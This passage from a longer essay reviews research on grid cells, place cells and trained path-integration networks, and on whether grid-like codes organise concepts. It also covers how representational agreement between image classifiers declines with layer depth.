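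The conjunctive cells are important evidence for this mechanism because they match the shifted sets of neurons in the model. Dorrell and Whittington report that connections between the two kinds of cell, estimated from the timing of their spikes, follow the shifted pattern. They also describe an experiment in which removing one type of glutamate receptor from the region in mice disrupted the grid cells, spared other spatial cells and made the mice worse at path integration.

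### Why a module contains copies of one pattern

Dividing neurons into modules lets them distinguish more positions. In a corridor with numbered floor tiles, 21 neurons can cover 21 tiles if each neuron stands for one tile, as in a simple place code. If the neurons are instead divided into modules of 5, 7 and 9, one neuron in each module is active at a time, and the neurons take turns as the animal walks. Tile 100 corresponds to neurons 0, 2 and 1 (the remainders after dividing 100 by 5, 7 and 9), and tile 101 to neurons 1, 3 and 2. The combination repeats only after 5 × 7 × 9 = 315 tiles.

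Updating the position after each step is also easy, because every module moves on to its next neuron, wherever the animal is. Neurons that fired at random sets of tiles could cover just as long a corridor, but the animal would have to learn the next combination separately for every tile.

Every neuron in the five-neuron module responds to tile 105 exactly as it does to tile 100, so even their combined activity can't distinguish the two tiles. If the brain only needed to encode position precisely, giving each neuron a different pattern would work better. Dorrell and Whittington therefore treat the translated copies as the clearest sign that grid cells serve path integration.

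### The first networks with grids

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a network of 100 units with looping connections. At each time step the network received a simulated animal's speed and direction and had to output the animal's x and y coordinates. Training also penalised high activity and large weights. Some units came to fire at points on a lattice, while others fired along a wall or in parallel bands. The wall units appeared first, as the corresponding cells do in young rats. Cueva and Wei suggested that such cells may be "a natural solution for representing space efficiently".

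However, the lattices differed from the brain's. They were roughly rectangular in square rooms and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal rooms, whereas real grid cells typically keep a hexagonal lattice in a square box. In the same year, Banino and colleagues reported in *Nature* hexagonal grids in a larger network. Other researchers later found that even the best units in that network were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

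That criticism came from a group with its own method for producing regular hexagons. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues proposed an explanation that combined the task with the mathematics of pattern formation in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, and gave a fuller account in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023). Their network had to output the activity of simulated place cells instead of coordinates. Two conditions mattered: the network's internal units could not have negative activity, and each place cell had a centre of excitation with a ring of inhibition around it.

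The ring of inhibition sets the spacing of the grid. One way to build such a place cell is to subtract a wide bump from a narrow one. If the two bumps have equal total weight, the strength of a wave with spatial frequency k in the result is proportional to

exp(−σ_E²k²/2) − exp(−σ_I²k²/2)

where σ_E is the width of the narrow bump and σ_I that of the wide one. This is zero for extremely long waves, because the two terms cancel, and it approaches zero for very short ones. With widths of 12 and 24 cm, it peaks at a wavelength of about 78 cm. A single bump has no such peak, since its strength is greatest for the longest waves.

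Requiring activity to be non-negative favours hexagonal patterns. Two waves at right angles add up to a square pattern that ranges from −2 to 2, while three waves at equal angles add up to a hexagonal pattern that ranges from −1.5 to 3. So a unit whose activity can't go below zero loses less of the hexagonal pattern.

Sorscher and colleagues tried three quite different architectures, and all three converged on the same patterns, forming square lattices when the place cells were broad and hexagonal lattices under the two conditions above. But one of the three was a feedforward network that took place-cell activity as its input and did no path integration, so the need to track movement can't explain its hexagonal lattices. Sorscher and colleagues traced the shared result to a problem all three networks had to solve, which was how to encode position so that one layer of connections could relate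 it to the chosen place-cell pattern.

### A search through 11,000 networks

If path integration were enough to produce grid cells, they should appear in most networks that learn it. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested this by training more than 11,000 networks to track position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres on each side. They varied the architecture, the units' activation function, the training method and the format of the position output. A network counted as having learned the task if its position error was under 10 cm, and as having grid cells if even one unit had a grid score, a measure of six-fold symmetry, above 0.8. They concentrated on settings that had already produced grids, which made grids more likely to appear.

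Most networks learned to track position, but few had even one grid-like unit. Networks trained to output coordinates or simple bump-shaped place cells did not form grids. Grids depended on a training target called a difference of softmaxes, which is a narrow bump minus a wide one, each scaled to the same total.

Small changes to this target removed the grids. Earlier papers had described bumps of equal height, although their code used bumps of equal total weight. When Schaeffer and colleagues used equal heights, no grids formed. The formula above suggests that this is because, on a flat floor, a bump twice as wide but of equal height has four times the total weight, so the long waves no longer cancel and they dominate the rest. In a dense search over bumps with other relative heights, one of 1,086 runs did better than the standard target, but two more runs with the same settings and different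 random seeds did poorly.

The successful networks also lacked some properties of the brain's grid cells. Each formed only one module, and the width of the target bump determined the spacing of the grid. Real place cells have firing fields of different sizes, and many have more than one field. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the targets this variety, the networks still tracked position accurately, but the grids disappeared.

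### The reply and the later exchange

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that their theory predicted these results. Hexagons appeared under the conditions the theory specified and not elsewhere. This is a fair defence of the theory, since networks with other targets don't refute it, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that learning to path-integrate is enough to produce grid cells.

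Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that the theory describes the targets, not path integration. They also disputed some of the theory's predictions. In the reply, grids had survived changes in target width between 11 and 13 cm. Over a range of 8 to 20 cm, they found the grids highly sensitive to width, even after enlarging their networks from 1,024 to 4,096 units to match the reply. They also found that banning negative activity encouraged square lattices as well as hexagonal ones, often within the same network.

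The two groups also disagreed about simple bump-shaped targets. Sorscher's group released code that produced square lattices from such targets. Schaeffer's group found that this result depended on a different architecture and on dropout, a training method that switches off units at random. With less dropout, the lattices vanished but the network could still track position.

Training details matter in other work too. Despite its title, *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) reports hexagonal grids only when training used a low learning rate and a strict cap on gradient size. Higher learning rates produced four-sided grids.

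A separate piece of evidence seemed to favour the trained networks. Nayebi and colleagues had found that such networks could predict recordings from the entorhinal cortex of a mouse almost as well as recordings from other mice could. Schaeffer's group suspected that the networks did well because their activity varied in many independent directions, which gives a regression more to work with. One measure of this is the participation ratio,

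(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one direction. Ten directions with equal variance give 10, while two directions with variances 9 and 1 give about 1.2. Predictive success rose roughly in line with the logarithm of this number, and other groups found the same relationship in studies of macaque vision and human hearing. The correlation does not prove that dimensionality is the cause. Still, it is a reason not to take good predictions of brain activity as proof that a network uses the brain's code.

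### Which conditions produce grid cells

Dorrell and Whittington think the two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. They find the need for careful tuning interesting but not a fatal problem, because the brain could have the right settings. They see a bigger problem in the inhibitory ring around each place cell, which experimenters haven't observed in the hippocampus, but other models produce grids without it.

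They conclude that grid cells are the best solution when the code must support path integration, represent position precisely for a decoder that can recognise combinations of active neurons, and respect biological limits, mainly that firing rates are low and never negative. The table gives the best code they found for each combination of the first two requirements when neurons are scarce and the biological limits apply.

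| | Linear measure of precision | Nonlinear measure of precision |
|---|---|---|
| No path integration | Place cells with one field | Place cells with several scattered fields |
| Path integration | One module of grid cells | Several modules of grid cells |

The corridor shows why the type of decoder matters. A decoder can tell whether the animal is on tile 100 by checking a single neuron under the simple place code, but it has to detect neurons 0, 2 and 1 together under the modular code. A linear decoder only adds up weighted activity, so it also responds partially to every tile that shares one or two of those neurons.

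When there are more neurons than positions to distinguish, place cells are the best code in all four cases. For example, a recurrent network in *Decoding the Cognitive map* learned place cells when it was trained to path-integrate and keep its position decodable. Efficient coding explains edge detectors well, but it does not favour grid cells unless path integration is also required.

The explanation still has gaps. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several modules emerge as the best solution, one from their own group and one from Schaeffer's. Both use the same nonlinear objective. No model that starts from a goal or a task also produces conjunctive cells.

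The mechanism in trained networks is also different. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, traced how information flowed through such a network. Velocity signals went first to band cells, which fire in parallel stripes. Band and grid cells then updated position together, and the grid cells output the result. According to Dorrell and Whittington, the band cells split movement across a floor into two one-dimensional problems and solve each with a ring attractor, and such networks can path-integrate without their grid cells. So the trained networks are more like the fly's ring than like the sheet that the standard model proposes for the mammalian brain.

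### A network with no position target

All the path-integration studies above used some form of position as the training target. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, 2026) removed that target. Its network received an incomplete, noisy observation of its surroundings, along with its speed and how far it had just turned, and had to predict the next observation. Only half of its 2,048 units received external input. Each unit was either excitatory or inhibitory, as most real neurons are, a constraint known as Dale's law.

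In the main run, 307 units met the criteria for place cells and 58 met those for grid cells. The place cells formed first, and the grid cells made up a single module. The network reproduced several findings from animals. For example, its grids broke up when walls turned the room into a maze of corridors, and they recovered when the network returned to the open room.

The number of place-like units varied less between runs than the number of grid-like units. Over ten random seeds, the network had an average of 299.4 place-like units, with a standard deviation of 4.9 (under 2% of the mean), and 30.0 grid-like units, with a standard deviation of 19.2 (64% of the mean). Wang and colleagues think part of the difference comes from how researchers score grids, since 542 units in the main run had some grid-like periodicity under a looser threshold.

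They also trained the network under 1,000 combinations of noise, memory decay and missing input. Place cells appeared in nearly all of them. Grid-like patterns, even by the looser threshold, were more common with more noise and did not form when too much input was missing. Without Dale's law, the number of grid cells fell from 58 to 3. When each unit could also learn a constant offset to its activity, no grid cells met the standard criteria, but place cells still formed. Removing the motion signal did not eliminate grid cells or place cells.

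Counts of cell types are only a rough guide to what a network represents. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, question how much importance neuroscientists give to cataloguing cell types. But the results fit the earlier sweeps. Networks under many different settings learn some information about position, and hexagonal firing patterns require additional conditions.

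### Position and hexagons as evidence

Systems that track position thus share a representation of position much more reliably than they share a code for it. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete similarly argue that any system that finds ripe apples in colour photographs will form some representation of round red objects, but that there are many ways to spread that representation over individual neurons. How a brain or network does this depends on its energy use, its number of neurons and the accidents of its evolution or training.

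This weakens the argument from circuits to concepts, since hexagonal patterns in a trained network mostly reflect the constraints and targets its designers chose. Hexagonal patterns in different mammals are not independent evidence either, because the animals may have inherited them from a common ancestor. The pattern also does not always carry over to three dimensions. In flying bats, each grid cell fires in many places, and these places have some local order but do not form a regular lattice, contrary to what most of the theories predict.

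The result fits better with the natural abstraction hypothesis itself, which is about variables. Position comes close to being a natural latent. Suppose the parts of the world are two groups of landmarks, and the animal knows which way it is facing. The view of either group is enough to roughly locate the animal, so redundancy holds approximately. Once the animal's position is known, the view of one group adds little information about the view of the other, so mediation also holds approximately. The hexagonal code has no such basis in the surroundings. Two spots one grid spacing apart produce the same activity throughout a module, even if one is beside a wall and the other is in the open.

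The 2026 model is also a partial test of Wentworth and Lorell's suggestion about systems that must cope with missing inputs. Its network had to cope with them and formed place cells, which carry information that can be recovered from several inputs.

The evidence for convergence on position is also limited. The 11,000 networks add little to it because researchers trained them to report position. The 2026 network wasn't trained to do this, but its designers made the observations at nearby locations similar, and location was the main thing in the simulation that it could usefully infer. A real environment also contains food, predators and other animals, and a system with limited capacity can represent only some of them.

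Position is also an unusually easy case because the geometry of a room fixes which locations are close together, and the animal never has to decide where one category ends and another begins. Categories such as "tool" or "friend" have no such built-in geometry, though some experiments on grid codes suggest that the brain supplies one by treating them as locations on a map.

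## Whether the brain's spatial code also organises concepts

In the 1940s the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats find their way with a cognitive map, an internal record of the distances and directions between places. In *Navigating cognition*, Bellmund, Gärdenfors and colleagues (2018) extend this proposal to thought in general, arguing that the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex, which contain place cells and grid cells, provide a geometric code for both physical space and other kinds of knowledge.

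The philosopher and cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors had already worked out a geometry for concepts. In a conceptual space, each dimension is a quality such as size or pitch, each thing is a point, and the distance between two points represents how different the things are. A concept is a region of the space, normally convex, which means that anything between two of its members is also a member.

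If this theory is right, the same circuit handles both space and concepts, so the step from circuits to concepts no longer depends on an analogy. This would directly support premise 3 of the extrapolation argument, that the same cause operates at higher levels.

### The stretchy-bird experiment

The best-known evidence comes from *Organizing conceptual knowledge in humans with a gridlike code*, by Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens (2016). They invented a "bird space" with two dimensions, neck length and leg length. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *How the brain makes sense with mental maps* (2016), 28 people trained for several hours on a computer game in which they changed the bird's shape and learned which shape went with each Christmas symbol.

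Kaya, Soltanipour and Treves (2020), in *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space*, report that on each trial in the scanner, the participant watched the bird change shape for one second and imagined the change continuing in the same way for four more. The participant then chose the symbol that the bird would have reached.

Each change is a straight path through bird space, although nothing moves across the screen. The path's direction depends on how fast the neck changes relative to the legs. With leg length on the horizontal axis, the path is at 45° if the neck and legs grow equally fast, and at about 63° if the neck grows twice as fast as the legs.

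Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which gives a slow and indirect measure of activity in very large groups of neurons. It can't pick out a single grid cell. Christian Doeller and colleagues had found a way round this in 2010, using a virtual arena. Neighbouring grid cells share the orientation of their lattice, and a hexagonal lattice looks the same after a turn of 60°. So the signal should rise and fall six times as the direction of movement θ goes through a full circle:

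signal ≈ b₀ + b cos(6(θ − φ))

φ is the orientation of that person's grid, b₀ is the average signal and b is the size of the effect. If φ is 10°, the signal is highest for movement at 10°, 70°, 130° and so on, and lowest halfway between these directions. Even random noise has some best-fitting φ, so researchers estimate φ from one part of the data and test it on another.

Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens found this pattern as people moved through bird space, in much the same brain regions that show it during spatial navigation. The orientation φ was consistent between sessions, whether they were less than an hour or more than a week apart. For the shorter interval, Constantinescu (2016, *Grid angle consistency between separate sessions acquired within the same day*) took φ from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, and tested it on a session recorded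 within half an hour.

The paper's whole-brain map of the six-fold signal is weaker evidence. Constantinescu (2016) explains in *Identifying hexagonally symmetric signals across the whole brain* that the statistics behind the map are very probably biased upwards. The team used the map only to choose regions and relied on the consistency of φ for their tests.

The task closely matched the conditions that favour grid cells in models of navigation. Participants had to path-integrate through a continuous plane of bird shapes rather than locations in a room. The result is therefore evidence that the cause of grid codes can operate outside physical space.

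The bird-space experiment is much weaker evidence about categories. Real herons have long necks, long legs and many other features in common, and the concept "heron" is useful because it explains why these features occur together. In bird space, neck and leg length could vary independently and the symbols were arbitrary, so there were no natural kinds and no pattern of this sort for a concept to explain.

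### How reliable is the six-fold signal?

A population of grid cells does not automatically produce a six-fold signal. The cells in a module cover the floor evenly, so their total activity is about the same everywhere and along every path. A six-fold signal therefore requires something that favours some directions over others. *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations* (2024) compares possible causes in simulations. The best explanation was that cells sensitive to heading prefer headings that line up with the grid's axes. An uneven distribution of the grids' shifts had no clear support, and there was too little data to judge whether the neurons' tendency to respond less after recent firing could cause the signal. The size of the signal also depended considerably on the routes people took.

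At least one group has failed to find the signal in ordinary navigation. Kransberg, Markus and colleagues (2025), in *Failure to replicate detection of grid‐cell like representations in human fMRI*, scanned 64 adults who moved passively through a virtual room and memorised where objects were. The average six-fold effect was 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.091 (p = 0.85). Electrodes in the brains of surgical patients have detected human grid cells, so this result casts more doubt on the scanning method than on the cells. Kransberg and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and a different choice of routes might have given a stronger signal. But the studies of concepts use the same scanning method, and there is no independent evidence that hexagonal firing should occur in them.

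Vowels offer a test in a space that people already use. Which vowel a listener hears depends mostly on how open the speaker's vocal tract is and how far forward the tongue narrows it. Kaya and colleagues played 22 Italian speakers artificial sounds that glided through this two-dimensional space in 30 directions, 12° apart, and recorded electrical activity from the scalp. The responses showed no clear symmetry, six-fold or otherwise, and seemed to follow phonetic features instead. The study could have missed a grid code, because scalp electrodes pick up little from a region as deep as the entorhinal cortex and each sound lasted only about a quarter of a second. Still, the brain may not need an abstract map where the senses already supply useful axes.

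Other experiments have found the signal in a wide range of spaces:

- *Spatially periodic computation in the entorhinal-hippocampal circuit during navigation* reports it in the entorhinal cortex for a space of Greebles, artificial objects that psychologists use to study recognition. The hippocampus showed a three-fold pattern instead.
- *Grid-like entorhinal representation of an abstract value space during prospective decision making* (2024) reports it for a space of values, with φ estimated from three runs of the task and tested on the fourth.
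- *Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations* (2023) reports it as people searched mentally through a space of molecules. Self-centred codes for the direction of the goal accompanied it.

People who learn a two-dimensional social hierarchy one relationship at a time also show the signal, even for pairs whose relationship they have to infer. But the result can depend on which brain region is used to estimate φ. In *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space* (2024), researchers tried several regions, and only two gave an orientation that fitted activity elsewhere in the brain. Trying more regions makes it more likely that one will fit by chance.

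Viganò and Piazza came closer to ordinary concepts by teaching people categories. Participants spent nine days learning to sort 16 objects, which varied in size and in the pitch of an accompanying sound, into four categories with invented names. Afterwards, activity in the right entorhinal cortex fitted a six-fold code for movement from one category to another, but not a four-, five- or seven-fold code.

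Bokeria, Henson and Mok (2021), in *Map-Like Representations of an Abstract Conceptual Space in the Human Brain*, found a problem with the layout of the four categories. They formed a square, so the possible directions of movement were 45° apart. A six-fold code treats two directions as equivalent if the angle between them is a multiple of 60°. The angles between different directions in the square were 45°, 90°, 135° and 180°, and only 180° is a multiple of 60°. But opposite movements, such as DUN to GAL and GAL to DUN, also involve the same two categories, so a region that encoded the categories but had no six-fold code would respond similarly to both.

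### Evidence from single neurons

Recordings from individual neurons avoid the uncertainty about what fMRI measures. *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment* (2024) lists rats, mice, bats, non-human primates and humans as species with grid cells in the entorhinal cortex. In rodents, grid cells have been found mainly in the entorhinal cortex and the regions next to it, whereas the human six-fold signal often appears in prefrontal areas. Primates may differ from rodents in where they have grid cells, or something other than grid cells may contribute to the signal.

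In rodents, the clearest case outside physical space involves sound. When rats used a joystick to change the pitch of a tone, neurons in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex fired at particular pitches. Some of these neurons also acted as place cells or grid cells when the rats explored a room. *Determinantal point process attention over grid cell code* (2024) cites this as part of its evidence that grid codes may be a general way of representing distance. Pitch has only one dimension, though, so these recordings could not have shown a hexagonal pattern.

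When macaques chose between rewards, both the slow electrical rhythm of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the firing of individual neurons there showed a grid-like code for movement through a two-dimensional space of values (how much rewards were worth to the animal). World Wide's *Learning in abstract value spaces* describes other recordings, in which single hippocampal neurons represented an abstract map of value during a learning task. These results make it reasonably likely that mammals reuse some of their spatial machinery. But they concern quantities that vary continuously, as positions do, rather than categories of things.

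### The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine

*The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (Whittington, Muller and colleagues, 2020) models how one circuit could handle both spatial and other kinds of relations. The model moves around an environment where each location has its own picture, and it has to predict the next picture.

Suppose the model sees a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig, and is about to go west for the first time. A system that had only memorised sequences would have to guess what comes next, but one that has learned how space works can predict the cat, because a step in each of the four directions leads back to the start. Family relations have similar rules. For example, your parent's sibling has a niece or nephew who may be you.

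The model keeps its knowledge of relations apart from its knowledge of particular environments:

1. One set of units represents location as a list of numbers g. After an action a, such as a step north, the model updates the list with g_new = σ(g W_a). The connections W_a are the model's learned knowledge of what that action does, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. No information about pictures enters this step.
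2. A second set of units represents the current picture, x.
3. The model multiplies every element of g by every element of x. Three location units and two picture units would give six products, each active only for one combination, such as "this location, with a cat". These products play the part of hippocampal cells.
4. The model stores each combination by strengthening the connections between units that are active together.
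5. To predict, it updates g for the step it is about to take and lets the memory fill in the matching picture. It can also go the other way and recover a location from a picture.

In a new environment, the model keeps W_a and forms new memories. It therefore reuses what it has learned about the relations between locations, even if the pictures are completely different.

After training, the location units included grid cells, band cells and cells that fire near borders or at a set distance and direction from an object. The model also matched recordings from animals in complex non-spatial tasks. Its main new prediction concerns remapping, the tendency of place cells to fire in different spots when an animal enters a different room. In the model, each hippocampal unit stays connected to the same location units, so its new spot should be one where those units are also active. Neuroscientists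 had thought the new spots were random, but Whittington and colleagues found the predicted relationship in place and grid cells recorded at the same time.

### The link with transformers

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, have a memory mechanism much like the one in step 5. Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, derive the connection. Let the rows of G be the codes of earlier locations and the rows of X the pictures seen there. A simplified version of the model's retrieval, and the corresponding operation in a transformer (called self-attention), are

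retrieved picture = α (g Gᵀ) X

retrieved picture = softmax(g Gᵀ / √d) X

where α is a constant and d is the length of the location code. Both compare the current location with every earlier one and then average the pictures, with the most weight on the closest match. The softmax function turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, if the cat's location scores 5 and the other three score 0, the cat gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or about 98% of the weight.

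The derivation covers a single step of retrieval, leaves out a nonlinearity and assumes that all memories are equally easy to retrieve. It also connects transformers to a model of the hippocampus, which may not match how the brain works. Within those limits, it is a good example of convergence on a mechanism, since the engineers who designed transformers did not have the brain in mind.

The codes converged only after further changes to the transformer. A transformer needs to mark each item's position, and the usual design gives every sequence the same fixed markers. Whittington, Warren and Behrens had their transformer compute the markers from its actions, as in step 1. They also made it match memories by location alone and use only earlier steps. When they trained it on many two-dimensional environments, its markers came to resemble grid and band cells. An ordinary language model doesn't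 have these changes and is trained on text instead of two-dimensional environments, so this result gives no reason to expect hexagonal codes in one.

### One map format, many possible concepts

Even if the theory is correct and every mind organises its knowledge with the same code, those minds could still have different concepts. Two atlases can use the same lines of latitude and longitude while one shows countries and the other shows soil types. The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine can reuse its knowledge in new environments only because its location code allows any picture to go with any location.

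Kazanina and Poeppel emphasise a similar independence in *The neural ingredients for a language of thought are available*, where they compare spatial cells to predicates in logic. The predicate RUN means the same thing whether John, Mary or a newly discovered creature is running. They add that finding such ingredients in the navigation system does not imply that all thought is spatial. The finding also doesn't show which predicates a mind will have.

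Two people may even place the same things at different points. Orloff (2025) tested for a grid-like code while people made choices, using coordinates estimated from each person's valuations. The code appeared in the entorhinal cortex (p = 0.021) and fitted these personal coordinates better than objective ones (p = 0.046). These findings have modest statistical support, but they are what one would expect if people share the code's format and differ in where they place things within it.

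A set of coordinates also does not determine where one category ends and the next begins. Sixteen objects in a four-by-four layout can be grouped into four quadrants, four rows or four columns. Viganò and Piazza's participants learned one particular set of categories because the experimenters taught it to them.

Gärdenfors's requirement that concepts be convex excludes some categories, but which ones depends on the dimensions. For example, suppose a category contains all birds whose neck length multiplied by leg length is less than 1. A bird measuring 4 by 0.2 and another measuring 0.2 by 4 both belong, since each has a product of 0.8. The bird halfway between them measures 2.1 by 2.1 and does not belong, since its product is about 4.4. If the map uses the logarithms of the lengths, the halfway bird measures about 0.89 by 0.89 and does belong, and the whole category becomes convex. The choice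 of scale also arises in practice. Kaya and colleagues plotted their vowels on a scale that is roughly linear for low frequencies and closer to logarithmic for high ones, because hearing works that way.

### What a shared format makes easier to learn

A defender of the theory can reply that a format still affects learning. A mind that represents things as points on a plane will easily learn that one thing lies between two others, or that two pairs differ in the same way. Since relations like these are concepts too, minds with the same format should find some of the same concepts easy to learn.

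Some evidence supports this reply. *Determinantal point process attention over grid cell code* describes networks that solved analogies between pairs of points, such as "(2, 3) is to (4, 4) as (10, 5) is to (12, 6)". The networks trained on points from a small region and could then solve analogies between points far outside it. They received the grid codes as input, along with a mechanism for choosing among them, so the result suggests that the format is useful but leaves open whether a learner would develop it unaided.

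*Flexible neural representations of abstract structural knowledge in the human entorhinal cortex* reports that entorhinal activity carried over between two non-spatial tasks that had different stimuli and sizes but the same underlying pattern of connections, a hexagonal grid. It found no clear evidence of such transfer when the items formed clusters instead.

That exception matters because much everyday knowledge is clustered or branching. *The emergence of organizing structure in conceptual representation* (Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum, 2018) discusses earlier models that arranged animals in a tree and colours in a ring. Those models could find trees and rings only because researchers had supplied those forms as options. A learner restricted to planes would have trouble with both, and a learner with many formats available would be less constrained.

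People's judgements of similarity don't always fit a map either. On any map, the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. Bokeria and colleagues point to older experiments by Tversky and Gati in which people's judgements of simple two-dimensional stimuli, like those in the brain-imaging studies, broke this rule. Suppose someone rates a bat 3 points away from a bird, because both fly, and 3 points away from a mouse, because both have fur, but rates the bird and the mouse 8 points apart. No map can show all three distances, because the detour from bird to mouse through the bat is only 6 points long. Theorists have repaired the geometric models with extra assumptions, though some problems remain.

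It is also unclear how much the code contributes to fast learning. *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps* (2025) examines a task in which people had to apply what they knew after a rotation. A grid-like signal in the parietal cortex rotated only after people's behaviour had changed, so it is very unlikely to have made the quick adjustment possible, although a code elsewhere in the brain might have.

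The most serious difficulty for the reply comes from a model that learns both places and categories. In *A multilevel account of hippocampal function in spatial and concept learning* (2023), groups of simulated neurons spread out over the model's inputs. When an animal explores a square room, it covers the floor evenly, so the groups settle into a regular arrangement and the units that monitor them fire in a grid-like pattern. Experience of concepts is less even, so the groups bunch together and the grid disappears. These results held across a wide range of model settings. If the brain works similarly, grid codes should be strongest in evenly filled spaces, like the one Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens designed, and weakest where experience falls into separate clumps, as it does for herons and sparrows.

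## How agreement between networks changes from early to late layers

Networks that classify photographs learn clumped categories, such as herons and sparrows, through a series of layers that researchers can inspect. Each layer takes the previous layer's activity as its input. The first layers respond to edges and colours, and the last ones mostly separate kinds of object, so a single network contains both the edge detectors that the extrapolation argument starts from and the concepts it extends to. Researchers can train several networks and measure how well they agree at each layer. If the cause that makes edge detectors alike also made concepts alike, agreement should stay high from the first layer to the last.

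### Agreement between image classifiers falls with depth

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) made an early attempt to measure this agreement in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four networks based on AlexNet from different random starting weights, and all four labelled about 59% of test images correctly. For each unit in one network, they found the unit in the same layer of another network whose responses correlated best with its own. In the first layer, 17% of units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% over the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

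A unit without a counterpart in another network doesn't necessarily carry unique information. One network might use six units to describe faces where another uses five, which leaves one of the six without a partner. Li and colleagues therefore also used several units in one network to jointly predict a unit in the other. Each prediction took about five units on average in the first layer and two or three in the second. In the deeper layers the predictions were poor, for reasons the researchers did not fully understand.

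In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) compared networks by the distances between their responses to different images, as in representational similarity analysis, so they didn't have to match units. They trained ten copies of a nine-layer network to sort small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. The copies differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights, and their accuracy ranged from 84.4% to 85.9%. Each copy saw 1,000 new images, 100 from each category, which gave 499,500 distances between pairs of images in every layer. They measured agreement between two copies as shared variance, the squared correlation between the copies' lists of distances.

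The copies agreed closely in the first layer, but by the last layer shared variance had fallen to 44% (a correlation of about 0.66). In a second architecture, it fell to 71%. Changing the random seed made about as much difference as training on an entirely separate set of images from the same categories. Among ten copies of AlexNet, however, shared variance fell to a low of 62% in the sixth layer, then rose to 84% in the next-to-last.

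Networks that differ only in their starting weights also behave differently. Fung, Ratan Murty and Rahnev (2025), in *Large behavioral differences among deep neural networks that share the same architecture*, compared such networks on three tasks, including object and digit recognition. Overall accuracy was similar, but the average image-by-image correlation between networks ranged from 0.203 to 0.836, depending on the aspect of behaviour measured.

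The fullest account of the decline comes from Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, who studied four larger image classifiers and used three measures of alignment:

- Linear regression, the most permissive, tests whether two layers carry the same information.
- Procrustes analysis, limited to rotations and reflections, tests whether they arrange the images in the same shape.
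- The permutation score allows only a reordering of the units, so it tests whether individual units correspond.

Suppose network A has two units with responses a and b. If network B has the same two units in the opposite order, the regression, Procrustes and permutation scores are all perfect. If B's units compute (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, the regression and Procrustes scores are still perfect, but the permutation score drops. If B's units compute a and a + b, only the regression score is perfect.

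Alignment was highest in the earliest layers and declined with depth on all three measures (regression, Procrustes and permutation). Kapoor and colleagues describe the deeper layers as still significantly aligned, with scores above 0.5, but the permutation score fell to 0.20 in one network. Procrustes scores were nearly as high as regression scores, so most of the difference between two networks is a rotation. Layers matched best with layers at similar depths, even across different architectures. The decline with depth also appeared in networks trained without labels and in vision transformers.

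Permutation scores were well above chance in the standard classifiers and fell when the researchers randomly rotated one network's activity, so individual units converge to some degree, not just the overall arrangement. The rotation made no difference in vision transformers. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the classifiers differ because their units' activity can't go below zero. Almost any rotation would produce negative values, so the networks can differ in little except the order of their units. The artificial glomeruli depended on a similar ban on negative connections, so in both cases the match between individual units owes a lot to a design choice.

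### Category averages agree where single images do not

Low agreement in the last layers could have two causes. The networks might arrange whole categories differently, with one placing cats near dogs and another placing cats near frogs. Or they might arrange the categories the same way but place individual images differently within each category.

Mehrer and colleagues separated these possibilities by averaging each network's responses to all 100 images in a category, then comparing the distances between the ten averages. In the last layer, the shared variance was 0.88 for the category averages, compared with 0.44 for individual images. Agreement on distances between images of the same category fell with depth much as it had for the full set. The relations between categories such as cats, dogs and trucks were thus fairly similar across networks, while the relations between individual cats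 varied much more.

Averaging reduces noise, so averages of any kind might agree better across networks than single images do. Mehrer and colleagues checked this by averaging random groups of images. These averages agreed less well than the category averages, with a 95% interval of 0.14 to 0.81.

The labels explain part of the result. All ten networks were trained with labels identifying the cat images, so a cat cluster in each is expected. But the labels contained no information about how the categories relate; they made a cat as different from a dog as from a truck. The shared arrangement must therefore come from the images, perhaps along with the shared architecture.

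A much larger study, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026), points to the same conclusion. It examined 162 models with different architectures, training goals and data. The researchers showed each model 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, then broke down the model's pattern of similarities between photographs into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a score, such as how strongly it belongs with pictures of food. The researchers rated each dimension by how consistently it recurred in the other 161 models, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match in every model.

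In the most widely shared tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variation in scores was between categories. In the least shared tenth, about 71% was within categories, among different pictures of the same kind of thing. Human raters saw a common object or concept in 80% of the highly shared dimensions, sometimes combined with a common look. They found no recognisable pattern in 78% of the least shared ones. At three earlier depths, the more widely shared dimensions were also easier to interpret, and they became more conceptual with depth.

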